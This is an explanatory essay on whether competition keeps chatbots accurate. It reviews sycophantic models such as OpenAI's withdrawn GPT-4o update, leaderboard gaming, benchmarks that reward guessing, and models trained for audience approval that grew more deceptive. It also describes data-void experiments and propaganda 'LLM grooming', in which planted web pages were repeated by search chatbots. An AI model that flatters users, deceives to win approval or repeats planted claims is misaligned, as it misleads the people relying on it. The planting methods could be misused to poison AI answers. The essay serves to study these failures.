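The objective version reduced users' approval, but extra sycophancy did not increase it, which suggests that a company gains little by making an already agreeable chatbot more so. The ratings came from discussions of matters of opinion, so they don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The experiment also didn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of tone, so a more polite objective chatbot might have lost less approval. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to improve their emails, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between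 versions.

The table also shows that a paragraph of instructions, which takes almost no effort to write, raised the model's accuracy under pressure from 60% to 82%. For the company, the main drawback of fixing this kind of error is that it may lose approval.

Some people object to flattery when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a ChatGPT user who found the flattery "really annoying" and could no longer trust the chatbot's evaluation. But users reported a problem with trust in only about 1.3% of the discussions in that study. Others welcomed the validation, including some who used ChatGPT for emotional support.

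### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced their anger and doubts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

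Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version, and the results suggested they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the users' approval, and it went with the users. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

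Supporters of market discipline can point to how quickly OpenAI withdrew the update after a public backlash, within days and without a legal order. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let such problems block a launch. In its account, OpenAI mentions early usage and internal signals but no loss of customers, so it may have acted to protect its reputation before anyone left.

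Still, the worse product had scored better on ordinary measures of customer satisfaction. The flattery became a scandal because it was extreme and reached everybody at once. A milder version might have passed the same user tests and remained in use.

In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation. Long-term satisfaction is a better guide if users eventually discover that a chatbot misled them. Personalisation could help a user who wants blunt answers, but it could also tailor the slant more closely to a user who doesn't. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened in general.

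### Rankings by popular vote

Zhang cites the changing leaders on Chatbot Arena as evidence of healthy competition. But votes there show only which answer people prefer, and a voter who doesn't know the truth can easily prefer a false one.

Preferences of this kind also shape training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that the people who rate answers for AI companies often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so models learn to sound sure. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Doubt was only a weak warning sign, since 64% of the answers that expressed it were wrong, compared with 40% of the rest.

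Companies can also rise in a ranking without improving their product. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined two million of the site's comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If a company tests 27 equally good versions and chance typically moves each score by 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

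The large companies also received more of the site's data, with Google and OpenAI each getting about a fifth. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) similarly warns that models may become too closely fitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

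*The Leaderboard Illusion* has several authors who worked for Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking, and its evidence ends in April 2025. The paper is more about whether the ranking is fair than whether chatbots tell the truth. But it weakens Zhang's example, because a chatbot that took the lead may have been better at winning votes without being more accurate.

### Training models to win an audience

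El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models purely to beat a competitor. They had two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 different customers, voters or social media users, who commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou trained the writing model to produce more messages like the winners. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then had the trained and untrained models compete on new material and used GPT-4o to check their messages for deception.

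The table gives the results of the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference.

| Job and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
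| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. After training, one pitch for a watch case said it was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, when the article said at least 78.

The paper's summary makes these results sound more dramatic. It reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Those figures are for the Qwen model on social media, which won 57.5% of its contests while its share of false posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. For each percentage point it gained, about four more posts in every thousand were false. The summary's figures for sales and elections also pair gains from one training run with harms from another. For sales, the 6.3% gain comes from the first method, while the 14% rise in deception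 comes from the second, in which the model gained 5.9 points.

Llama's social media posts became more accurate as they became more popular, so pleasing an audience doesn't always require deception. Whether it does depends on what the audience rewards and on how the model was already behaving.

The audiences were also simulated, which limits what the experiment can show about market discipline. A simulated customer never receives the watch case and discovers that it isn't silicone. It can't leave a bad review, warn a friend or refuse to buy from that seller again, and no competitor points out the lie. El and Zou did show pairs of pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This is almost exactly what the simulation had predicted, but it shows only that the pitches appealed to people before they bought anything, not that the false claims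 caused the appeal.

Rentschler and Samad's students, by contrast, became more accurate when they competed. Their receivers saw an accuracy rating for each message, whereas El and Zou's audiences saw only the messages. Competition rewarded persuasiveness instead of accuracy when the audience couldn't see how accurate a message was. Chatbot users are usually closer to El and Zou's audiences, except when they soon find out whether an answer worked.

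### Tests that reward guessing

Published tests could provide the missing accuracy rating, and companies use them to advertise their models. But Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that the leading tests reward guessing. They compare a model to a student taking an exam that gives no credit for a blank answer. If two models have learned the same facts, but one answers "I don't know" when uncertain and the other always guesses, the second will score higher because some of its guesses will be right.

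A model can learn spelling from patterns, but some ignorance is unavoidable because facts such as a stranger's birthday follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, the theory predicts that after initial training the model will invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Later training can teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but that lowers its score on most tests.

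Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If even a twentieth of a point were deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score higher.

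Ordinary users might favor o4-mini, as the test does. If they noticed every refusal but only one wrong answer in five, they would notice about 16 failures from o4-mini and 57 from the newer model over 100 such questions. This may help explain why, between 2024 and 2025, chatbots almost stopped refusing questions about the news.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that test could score "I don't know" below an otherwise fair answer containing invented facts.

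In another test of four leading models, a simple fix had each model answer a question twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from about 44% to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern. A company that adopted the fix would give its customers far fewer falsehoods but drop in the rankings.

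Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how each question will be marked. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, for example, guessing raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 75% sure. When the marking scheme was stated, the repair improved all four models' scores, whatever the penalty. A cautious model can also guess when told that errors carry no penalty, which shows how many questions it can answer correctly. Under that instruction, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got slightly more right than o4-mini.

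OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests that outsiders write, because OpenAI itself chooses how to train its models and which scores to publish. But the arithmetic is still correct, and it applies to every company whose customers look at those scores.

### Who pays for accuracy?

Companies sometimes compete on having fewer errors. OpenAI advertises that GPT-5 has "significantly fewer hallucinations", and its figures show that it accepted slightly lower accuracy in the smaller version in exchange for far fewer wrong answers. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, but they cite Google's Gemini 3 announcement as an example of using plain accuracy on SimpleQA as a headline figure.

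Business buyers have a stronger reason than most consumers to pay for a model that gives fewer wrong answers. They can test models on their own work, where they know the right answers, and they bear the cost of mistakes. Suppose an insurer spends $50 correcting each wrong answer and $5 having an employee handle each question the model declines. On 100 questions like those in SimpleQA, wrong answers and declined questions would cost the insurer $3,755 with o4-mini and $1,560 with GPT-5-thinking-mini. The insurer would pay extra for GPT-5-thinking-mini, even though its accuracy score is lower. Buyers have no such reason when the mistakes harm someone else, as when a website fills its pages with generated articles.

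If companies improve a model for the insurer, the public may benefit too, because the same model can run a consumer chatbot. But Naveed and Fain changed a model's accuracy under pressure with instructions alone, so a company could instead sell a strict version to insurers and give everyone else an agreeable one.

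## Are rival chatbots independent enough to check one another?

A user who wonders whether a chatbot is guessing or flattering them can put the same question to a rival. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model, most readers learn of an outlet's errors from other outlets' reports. But a second source helps only if it tends to be right where the first is wrong. If two chatbots make the same mistakes, the second will confirm the first one's error and leave the user more confident in it.

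### How much a majority adds

Suppose one system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and five weaker systems are each right 80% of the time. A user could ask all five and go with the majority. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one system's mistake on a question makes the others no more likely to get it wrong. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are:

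- exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205;
- exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410;
- all five are right with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328.

These add up to 94%, so five weak systems together beat the strong one.

Now suppose that on half the questions all five give one shared answer, which is still right 80% of the time. The majority is right on 80% of that half and 94% of the other half, or 87% overall. The user would do better to ask the single strong system. The five lose their advantage once they share an answer on about 30% of questions.

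| Whom the user asks | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The strong system | 90% |
| One of the five weaker systems | 80% |
| All five, with independent errors | 94% |
| All five, sharing one answer on half the questions | 87% |

The second row is the usual case, since even people who use several chatbots often use them for different tasks.

Shared answers also make agreement misleading. A unanimous answer from the five systems is wrong about 0.1% of the time if they are independent, but 15% of the time if they share half their answers. The user has no way to tell which case applies.

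Market discipline depends largely on how many of one chatbot's errors a rival would expose. In every hundred questions, the first of two of these systems gets 20 wrong. If the two are independent, the second contradicts the first on 16 of those 20. If they share half their answers, it contradicts the first on only eight. A user who learns of a shared error in some other way also has less reason to leave, because the rival gives the same wrong answer.

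### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors in multiple-choice test results. One set covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set, which covered 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

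Some of this agreement may be harmless. Wrong options are rarely equally tempting, so even people who had never met would often choose the same one. And if the official answer to a question is mistaken, good models that all answer correctly will appear to share an error. Either could help explain the most worrying result, that more accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if different companies had made them. If that result reflects real errors, competition makes chatbots better but also makes each one less useful for catching the mistakes the others still make.

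The 60% figure describes which wrong answer two models choose, not how often both are wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the second quantity. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are independent. The first part is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the overlap due to correlation.

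Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 freely downloadable models on five sets of true and false claims. Choosing two models from different families, instead of the same one, lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, the formula implies that this change reduces the share accepted by both only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Cutting each model's error rate from 10% to 7% would reduce that share more, from 4.2% to 2.8%, with the correlation still at 0.36.

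Mixing model families had just as small a measured effect. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Both methods used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, so the figures for consumer chatbots could differ. Gorbett and colleagues also cite a study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much independent information as two.

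Shared errors affect the correction market too, because testers increasingly use one model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge gave models less accurate than itself higher scores than they deserved, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also marked down more accurate models when they correctly answered questions it would have got wrong.

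### Similar answers to open questions

Most requests to chatbots are open-ended rather than multiple-choice. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different models also give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, and that this threatens human creativity. In its main example, it found that the models' responses to a request for a metaphor involving time fell into just two groups.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the responses did not fall into two groups. They also objected to using the similarity between answers to unrelated requests as the standard of comparison, because any two answers about time will resemble each other more than they resemble an answer about cooking. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the hivemind is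 real. They found that different instructions reliably made the answers more varied.

Neither study directly addresses truth, because two chatbots that both compare time to a river have not made a mistake. The similarity would matter for a question like what caused a war, because several chatbots might all leave out the same cause.

### Why the mistakes coincide

Chatbot companies train their models on much of the same public text, so a falsehood that is common online can reach all of the models. A company could make its model more independent by choosing its training text more carefully. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a European language model removed propaganda sites from its training text. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had done this.

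Models also learn from one another. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, and the web pages they collect for training now include a great deal of chatbot text. An error in one company's model can therefore pass into another's. Companies disclose little about their training data, so it is hard to know how many shared errors arise this way.

Kim and colleagues found that models built on the same base shared more errors. Two versions of Meta's Llama gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. For a Google model and one from a company called Writer, the figure was over 99%, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A customer who compared those two products would have learned almost nothing from their agreement. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe a similar case in which one company owns several outlets and has them all confirm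 the same report, but the agreement between chatbots need not have been intentional.

Web search is a third possible cause, but rival chatbots' sources differ more than one might expect. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put the same questions to ten AI search services, four mainly English and six mainly Chinese, and listed the 20 websites that each cited most. On average, two services shared only about seven of their 20 sites, though Google's AI and Grok shared eight of their top ten. Some of the Chinese services strongly favoured their own companies' sites.

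Chatbots that draw on different sources should make more independent errors, provided that different sources exist. If only one page on the web mentions a subject, every chatbot that searches for it will find that page or nothing. Researchers call such a subject a *data void*, and it is an obvious target for anyone who wants to mislead several chatbots at once.

### Planting a false page

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 claims on subjects with little or no reliable coverage and published one web page about each. Twenty-five days later they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the claims. They asked, for example, why so many small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were painted red. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source. Only about a quarter of the answers that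 used or cited a planted page warned the user about it.

Much depended on where the page was.

| Location of the planted page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established website | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New website, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers found no significant difference between the three chatbots overall, and concluded that users could not reliably protect themselves by switching chatbots. Asking in a sceptical tone didn't reliably help either. But the table shows that Gemini used far more of the pages on the established site than ChatGPT did, and far fewer of those on new sites. Someone who asked both would sometimes have noticed that their answers conflicted, or at least that only one of them gave any information.

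Liu and colleagues planted articles on nine publishing platforms that the ten search services often cited. Within a week, eight of the ten had cited an article about a concept the researchers had invented. Once a service started citing the articles, it cited them in an average of 63% of its answers about the concept. When the articles covered a subject already widely discussed online, only three services cited them, and did so in 19% of their later answers. Phrases unique to the articles appeared in 32% of answers about the invented concept but in under 4% of answers about the familiar subject.

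This kind of publicity is also cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a marketing firm $14 to promote a fake research topic. The firm published 13 posts, and one AI search service cited them within an hour. A single purchase is weak evidence of how often such firms succeed.

Businesses have an obvious motive to do the same. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 150 brands. Risky sites, such as imitations of real shops, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, so the choice of chatbot did matter here. Market discipline also has a better chance of working here than it does with a false claim about an air show, because a shopper who gets cheated soon finds out.

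### Has Russian propaganda misled many chatbots?

The best-known suspected case of large-scale planting is the Pravda network, a group of websites promoting the Russian government's views. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that its 150 sites write nothing original and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of them had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Researchers therefore suspect that the articles are meant for AI systems, and call the tactic *LLM grooming*. In early 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories and found that the chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers.

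Alyukov and colleagues, who attribute such errors to gaps in reliable coverage, got a very different result. They gave four chatbots 13 prompts, some from NewsGuard and some their own, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim. Eight per cent mentioned a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. Almost all of those mentions were in answers to very specific questions that closely matched stories on the network's sites. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the sites would have turned up in answers to broader questions too. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

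A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), also found little sign of the Pravda network in 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 election. In Russian, 34.6% of the answers cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But the network supplied only 1% of those hostile citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and hostile citations did not increase as the election approached. The answers were generally factual, though voters were rarely told that a source had links to a state.

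These results do not entirely support the data-void explanation either, because the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. The language of the question seems to have mattered more than a shortage of information. A Latvian voter who compared four assistants in Russian might therefore have got less variety than one who asked a single assistant in both Russian and Latvian.

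The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) shows that two rival chatbots can repeat claims from the same sources but treat them differently. The organization asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that appeared on pro-Kremlin sites but had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude repeated the claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%. When they repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true 28% of the time and Mistral 48%. Claude flagged or contradicted 60% of the claims it repeated, and Mistral 20%.

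Mistral was asked whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and it answered yes, citing the Russian defence ministry. GDI says the capture had not happened. Claude gave the ministry's claim but added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. Asking Mistral again might have helped, since its eight answers to the question ranged from accepting the claim to finding no evidence for it.

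GDI also tried blocking a list of 191 sites from Claude's searches. This cut the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim barely changed, going from 10 to 13. Other sites had probably copied the same claims, though the numbers are small.

### When every paper printed the same dispatch

Newspapers had the same weakness when they relied on a news agency. On 7 November 1918 the United Press reported that Germany had signed an armistice, four days before it did. Papers across the United States printed the report, and crowds filled the streets to celebrate. A reader who found the story in three papers might have felt sure of it, but all three were relying on one source. The check came from a rival agency, the Associated Press, which had its own correspondents and did not confirm the story.

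The number of independent sources in that market was therefore closer to the number of agencies than to the number of newspapers. The equivalent for chatbots is the number of separately trained models and separately researched web pages, which may be much smaller than the number of brands.

Newspaper readers had two advantages over chatbot users. Papers often printed the agency's name with the story, so a careful reader could see that two papers shared a source. A chatbot's citations can reveal a shared web page, but not that two models learned an error from the same training text. An agency also had a reputation to protect among editors who bought its reports every day and could change supplier. In Klein and Leffler's terms, that reputation was a large bond, which an anonymous person who plants a web page does not have to lose.

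As Claude's answer about Volnoye shows, a chatbot can read a dozen reports in seconds and tell the user that they all go back to one ministry, something few newspaper readers in 1918 could have done.

### If rivals have different aims

Chatbots can also mislead people because the companies behind them have different goals from their users. Competition may be better suited to that problem. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, several biased advisers can serve a person almost as well as one who shares that person's goals exactly.

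The main example is a doctor who consults AI systems that favour particular drug companies. Suppose companies A and B each run a system. Both value the patient's benefit, but each also gets a bonus worth 3 points when the doctor prescribes its own drug, so neither shares the doctor's aims. But if A's and B's drugs are the only choices, the average of the two companies' aims is the patient's benefit plus 1.5 points, whichever drug the doctor chooses. Because the 1.5 points are the same for both drugs, they cannot affect the choice, and the average matches the doctor's aims exactly.

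In general, let *u* be the user's benefit from an action in a given state of the world, and *U*₁ to *U*ₖ the benefits to the *k* providers. The condition is that there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|*w*₁*U*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c* − *u*| ≤ *ε*

for every action and every state of the world. Here *ε* is the largest gap between the mixture and the user's own aims. Suppose also that an adviser who shared the user's aims could tell them enough to choose the best action. The theorem then says that in any equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its system alone, the user does at most 2*ε* worse on average than with such an adviser.

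The proof starts from the fact that the doctor would make the best choice if either company switched to complete honesty. In equilibrium, neither company would gain from switching. The doctor's gain is the average of the two companies' gains, so the doctor would not gain either and must already be choosing as well as possible.

The guarantee weakens if neither company gains from one of the options. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe a generic drug that earns neither company a bonus. The average is now 1.5 points higher for the two branded drugs than for the generic. The best constant splits that difference, so *ε* is 0.75 and the doctor could lose up to 1.5 points of patient benefit.

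The theorem also assumes a very capable user. In the main version, the doctor knows how each system behaves, consults all of them and draws the right conclusion from their combined answers. In another version, she tries every system, works out which would lead to the best decisions on average, and uses only that one. This version needs no extra assumptions about how information is spread, but the doctor must be able to measure how well each system serves her. An insurer that tests chatbots on its own claims might be able to do this, but most people cannot.

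If every company has the same bias, no weighted average of their aims can remove it. Suppose each company gains 3 points whenever its chatbot agrees with the doctor's first guess, because doctors like to be agreed with. Every weighted average then includes those 3 points, so adding more companies with the same incentive to flatter would not help.

The theorem also doesn't rule out a shared factual error. Collina and colleagues assume that all the providers have the same information, and they compare the outcome with what a perfectly aligned adviser could achieve with it. If the only page about a drug is a planted one, even that adviser has no better information, so the theorem can hold exactly while every adviser sincerely recommends the wrong drug.

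The researchers also tested how easily a mixture can match a person's aims. In one test, a language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios, then judged them again under up to 100 rewordings of its instructions. The best mixture of the reworded versions came much closer to the original judgements than any single version did. Tests with film ratings and people's answers to opinion polls gave similar results. The best mixture can't do worse than its best member, because it could give that member all the weight, so only the size of the improvement is informative. The tests also concerned tastes and values, where averaging can cancel differences, rather than facts that every model gets wrong.

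### Answers side by side

A tool that shows several models' answers on one screen saves people from consulting each model separately. Chatbot Arena does this with pairs of answers, but it records which answer people prefer, not whether the comparison helped them spot an error.

Suppose such a tool compared the two systems in the earlier example, which are each right 80% of the time, share half their answers and answer the rest independently. On 100 yes-or-no questions they would disagree about 16 times, and each would be right in eight of those cases. The tool would flag those 16 questions without showing which answer was right. On another 12 questions both systems would give the same wrong answer, so the tool would not flag them.

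Showing users many chatbots' answers together could even harm the most accurate company. If four chatbots repeat a planted claim and a fifth rejects it, a user who trusts the majority will conclude that the fifth is wrong. The fifth company then faces the same temptation as a newspaper editor with an implausible finding, and might do better to repeat the claim.

A tool could find some shared errors by asking each question in two opposite ways. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of asking separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models answer yes to both, they must share a mistake, and the tool can detect it without knowing the correct answer. In the models' written answers, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true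 one.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a program to pick out false claims among those that two models both accepted. Given one false claim and one true one, it rated the false one more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of claim, but only about 65% on new kinds. Guessing would achieve 50%. The program read the models' internal activity, which the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep private, so an independent comparison site could not use this method on those chatbots.

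## What changes when one generator supplies most answers?

Comparing chatbots helps only if there are at least two and they run on different models. A *dominant generator* is a single chatbot or underlying model that supplies most of the answers people receive. If one chatbot has nearly all the users, everybody knows which company made a mistake, but dissatisfied users have no similar product to switch to. If a hundred chatbots run on one model, users can switch but will keep getting the same mistakes, perhaps without knowing why.

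Neither describes the market of late 2026, when ChatGPT received just over half of visits to chatbot websites and its main rivals ran their own models. But American newspapers moved far towards both.

### The town with one newspaper

The number of American newspapers peaked in 1909 and has fallen since, according to Lebovic's *Anti-Monopoly in the Media Industries*. In the 1940s a private commission led by Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago investigated whether the press was still free. Only one in twelve cities with a daily paper had competing dailies, according to Nieman Reports' *1947* (1947), which summarised the commission's findings. In a hundred places, the owner of the only newspaper also owned the only radio station.

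The commission also found that newspapers shared suppliers, much as chatbots can share an underlying model. Three press services supplied papers that accounted for 99.8% of the country's daily circulation. One businessman, John H. Perry, provided the inside pages of 3,000 of the 10,000 weeklies, so people in different towns read much the same contents under different titles.

It is less clear that papers got worse when they lost their rivals. In theory they could get better. Cagé (2014) modelled a town where a newspaper must pay for quality before it knows how many copies it will sell. If readers differ a lot in what they will pay for a good paper, one of two competing papers will be better than a monopolist's paper and the other will be worse. If readers are much alike, both will be worse than the monopolist's.

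The best evidence on mergers comes from Sweden, where more than half of newspapers changed owners between 2014 and 2022. Garz and Ots (2025), in *Media consolidation and news content quality*, collected over two million articles from 108 papers. Research assistants rated a small sample for qualities such as objectivity and the separation of news from opinion, and language models trained on those ratings scored the rest. Quality rose slightly, and a comparison with papers that had not merged suggested the mergers were a main cause. The merged companies closed local offices and put part of the savings into deeper reporting. But the number of articles shared between papers with the same owner more than quadrupled.

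An article with an objective tone and no opinion can still get a figure wrong. When several papers run the same article, the mistake reaches all their readers, and none of those papers gains by exposing it. The invented reading list reached readers in two cities this way.

The US Justice Department blocked a merger of two Minneapolis newspapers. In *Ownership Consolidation and Product Quality*, Fan (2010) simulated the merger's effects. The better newspaper would have improved and the other would have declined, as measured by the space for news and the numbers of reporters and opinion staff. Annual subscription prices would have risen by $32 for one newspaper and $13 for the other. Readers would have lost $4.02 million in all, and the publishers would have gained $15.03 million.

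Local politics seems to suffer more. L'Heude estimates that consolidation explains about a third of the decline in American newspapers' coverage of local politics, and changes in what readers wanted explain the rest. After Cincinnati lost its second paper, fewer people ran for office, incumbents won more often and turnout fell, according to Rebuild Local News' *Research on Local News*. But Cagé later found that turnout in French towns fell when they gained a paper. Both results could be right, since a new paper may divide a small market and a closure may remove a working newsroom. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how well informed a town is.

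The evidence on slant is just as mixed. Ho and Quinn, in *Viewpoint Diversity and Media Consolidation*, compared more than 1,600 editorial positions that 25 leading papers took between 1988 and 2004. According to their summary for Stanford Law School, the San Francisco Chronicle's views stayed stable after the Hearst company bought it, while the New York Times and the Boston Globe switched positions after the Times bought the Globe. A merger in Atlanta may have exposed more readers to more viewpoints. George (2001) points out in *What's Fit To Print* that an owner with two papers has a reason to keep them different, because otherwise they take each other's readers. Partisan coverage in general kept declining through the decades when one-newspaper towns became more common.

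Losing a rival therefore did not reliably make newspapers worse or more partisan. We still don't know whether it made them less accurate, because these studies measured staff, subjects, style and opinions rather than factual errors.

### What a sole newspaper owed its readers

The sole papers did not become more partisan, possibly because journalists came to think a monopoly carried special duties. The Hutchins Commission wanted the largest publishers to behave like *common carriers*, businesses such as railways that have to serve everyone. These publishers would print important ideas that contradicted their own, because most people would otherwise never come across them. The commission also urged papers to criticise one another, which an unwritten rule discouraged.

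The commission publicly opposed government control, warning that it might kill press freedom while trying to cure it. But the National Communication Association's *Forgotten Lessons for Journalism's Future* describes unpublished discussions in which the commission considered a federal agency to regulate newspapers' content, especially in one-newspaper towns, and citizen councils to oversee the local press.

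The idea that a monopoly newspaper has a special duty lasted. When Honolulu was left with one daily in 2010, Civil Beat's *What it means to be a one-newspaper town* (2010) argued that the Star-Advertiser should now print opposing views on its editorial page. Civil Beat was a new local outlet, so this argument came from a competitor.

A norm of balance is attractive when customers can't leave, because it doesn't depend on their leaving. But it addresses the range of opinion more than accuracy. A column from the other side does not correct a wrong number in a news story. Such a norm can also backfire when it becomes law. According to the American Antitrust Institute's *News Markets Commentary* (2025), federal regulators dropped the balance rule for broadcasters after concluding that it had led stations to avoid controversial subjects. A dominant chatbot company under a similar rule could comply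 by refusing political questions.

### Why it costs more to silence many outlets

A monopoly is also easier for a government to control. Besley and Prat (2006) explain why in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*. In their model, news outlets have proof that a politician is bad, and the politician offers them money or favours to keep quiet.

Suppose a politician wants to keep six news outlets from publishing a scandal. The story would bring $10 million in sales and advertising to an outlet that had it to itself, and the six would share that amount if they all published. The politician has to silence all six, because a single outlet can expose the scandal. If five accept payment and the sixth refuses, the sixth earns the full $10 million. Any of the six could be the one that refuses, so the politician has to offer each of them $10 million, or $60 million in total.

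The politician also has to pay the money without getting caught. Suppose it costs $2 to deliver $1 of benefit, for instance through a wasteful contract. In general, buying silence pays if

*N* × *τ* × *a* < *r*

where *N* is the number of outlets, *τ* is the cost of delivering one dollar, *a* is what a lone outlet would earn from the story, and *r* is what staying in office is worth to the politician. If *r* is $100 million, silencing one outlet costs $20 million and is a bargain. Silencing four costs $80 million and is still worthwhile. Silencing six would cost $120 million, so the politician doesn't try, and voters learn the truth.

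Besley and Prat extend the model in two relevant ways. First, high entry costs keep the number of outlets, *N*, low, which makes capture easier. Second, if outlets differ in how well they investigate, the politician needs to buy only the good ones because the others will not find the story, so adding careless outlets does not make capture more expensive.

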